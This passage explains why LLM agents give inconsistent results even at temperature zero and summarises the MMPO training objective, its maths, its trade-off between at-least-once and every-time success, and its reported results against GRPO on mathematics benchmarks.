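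Software that picks the most likely token at every step may also miss the most likely complete answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. Ten equally likely continuations follow A, but only one follows B. The software picks A and produces an answer with a 6% probability, although the answer starting with B had a 40% probability.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all variation. Rabanser and colleagues did this for every model that allowed it, and outcomes still varied between attempts. They attribute this to sources such as tiny rounding differences, which can depend on how many other requests a server is handling. If a rounding difference changes an early token, the agent may call a different tool, which can change the rest of the attempt.

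Models designed to reason at length didn't let users set the temperature, so they ran at their default settings. Rabanser and colleagues say that their results may overstate the consistency of agents that need some randomness to reach their best accuracy. They didn't run the same agents with ordinary sampling, so their results don't show how much setting the temperature to zero improved consistency. Li and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for most models, but on different tasks, so comparing the two studies wouldn't show this either.

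### Training on the distribution of failure rates

Ordinary training minimises a model's average failure rate, whether the failures are spread over all problems or concentrated in a few. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, propose an objective that takes the distribution into account. If f is the probability of failing on a given problem, their method, Multi-Moment Policy Optimization (MMPO), minimises the average over problems of

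f + f² + … + f^T

MMPO minimises a sum that, when 1 is added, equals the expected number of attempts needed for a first success, with the count capped at T + 1. It therefore minimises a kind of time to goal, measured in attempts. The main experiments use T = 4.

By this measure, the coin-toss agent needs 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 = 1.94 attempts on average. The fixed-half agent needs one attempt on half the problems and reaches the limit of five on the rest, for an average of 3. The coin-toss agent therefore scores better under MMPO, even though it has the worst possible outcome consistency. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, among policies with the same average failure rate, those with failures spread more evenly across problems score better on this objective.

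This preference has a cost for anyone who needs repeated success. For any agent with average success a,

(chance of at least one success in two) + (chance of two successes) = 2a

If two agents have the same average success rate and make two attempts at each task, the one with the higher chance of succeeding at least once has a lower chance of succeeding both times, by the same amount. MMPO favors a higher chance of at least one success, which makes sense for mathematics problems, where a checking program can pick out a correct answer from several. It would be a poor fit for an agent that issues refunds and gets only one attempt.

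MMPO gives harder problems more weight in training. With T = 4, a problem that the model fails 90% of the time gets 6.6 times the weight of one that it fails 10% of the time. Training for at least one success in four attempts would give the harder problem 729 times the weight. Zhang and colleagues argue that such extreme weights can reduce average success.

The MMPO experiments trained two small models on mathematics and compared MMPO with GRPO, a standard method that scores each answer against other answers to the same problem. For the larger model, with 4 billion parameters, average success over five benchmarks was 47.6% with MMPO and 45.0% with GRPO. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts was 66.2% with MMPO and 62.2% with GRPO. For the smaller model, MMPO's average was only 0.8 percentage points higher, and it did worse than GRPO on two of the five benchmarks. The reported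 scores for every method come from the training checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, which probably makes all the scores somewhat too high.

MMPO also made success rates more even across problems, as the theory predicts. Values of T above 4 gave substantially worse results, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to training with only eight answers per problem, too few to estimate the higher powers of f accurately. The main results don't include the chance of solving a problem every time. That chance could have gone up or down, because MMPO raised average success, which tends to increase it, but also spread success more evenly, which tends to reduce it.
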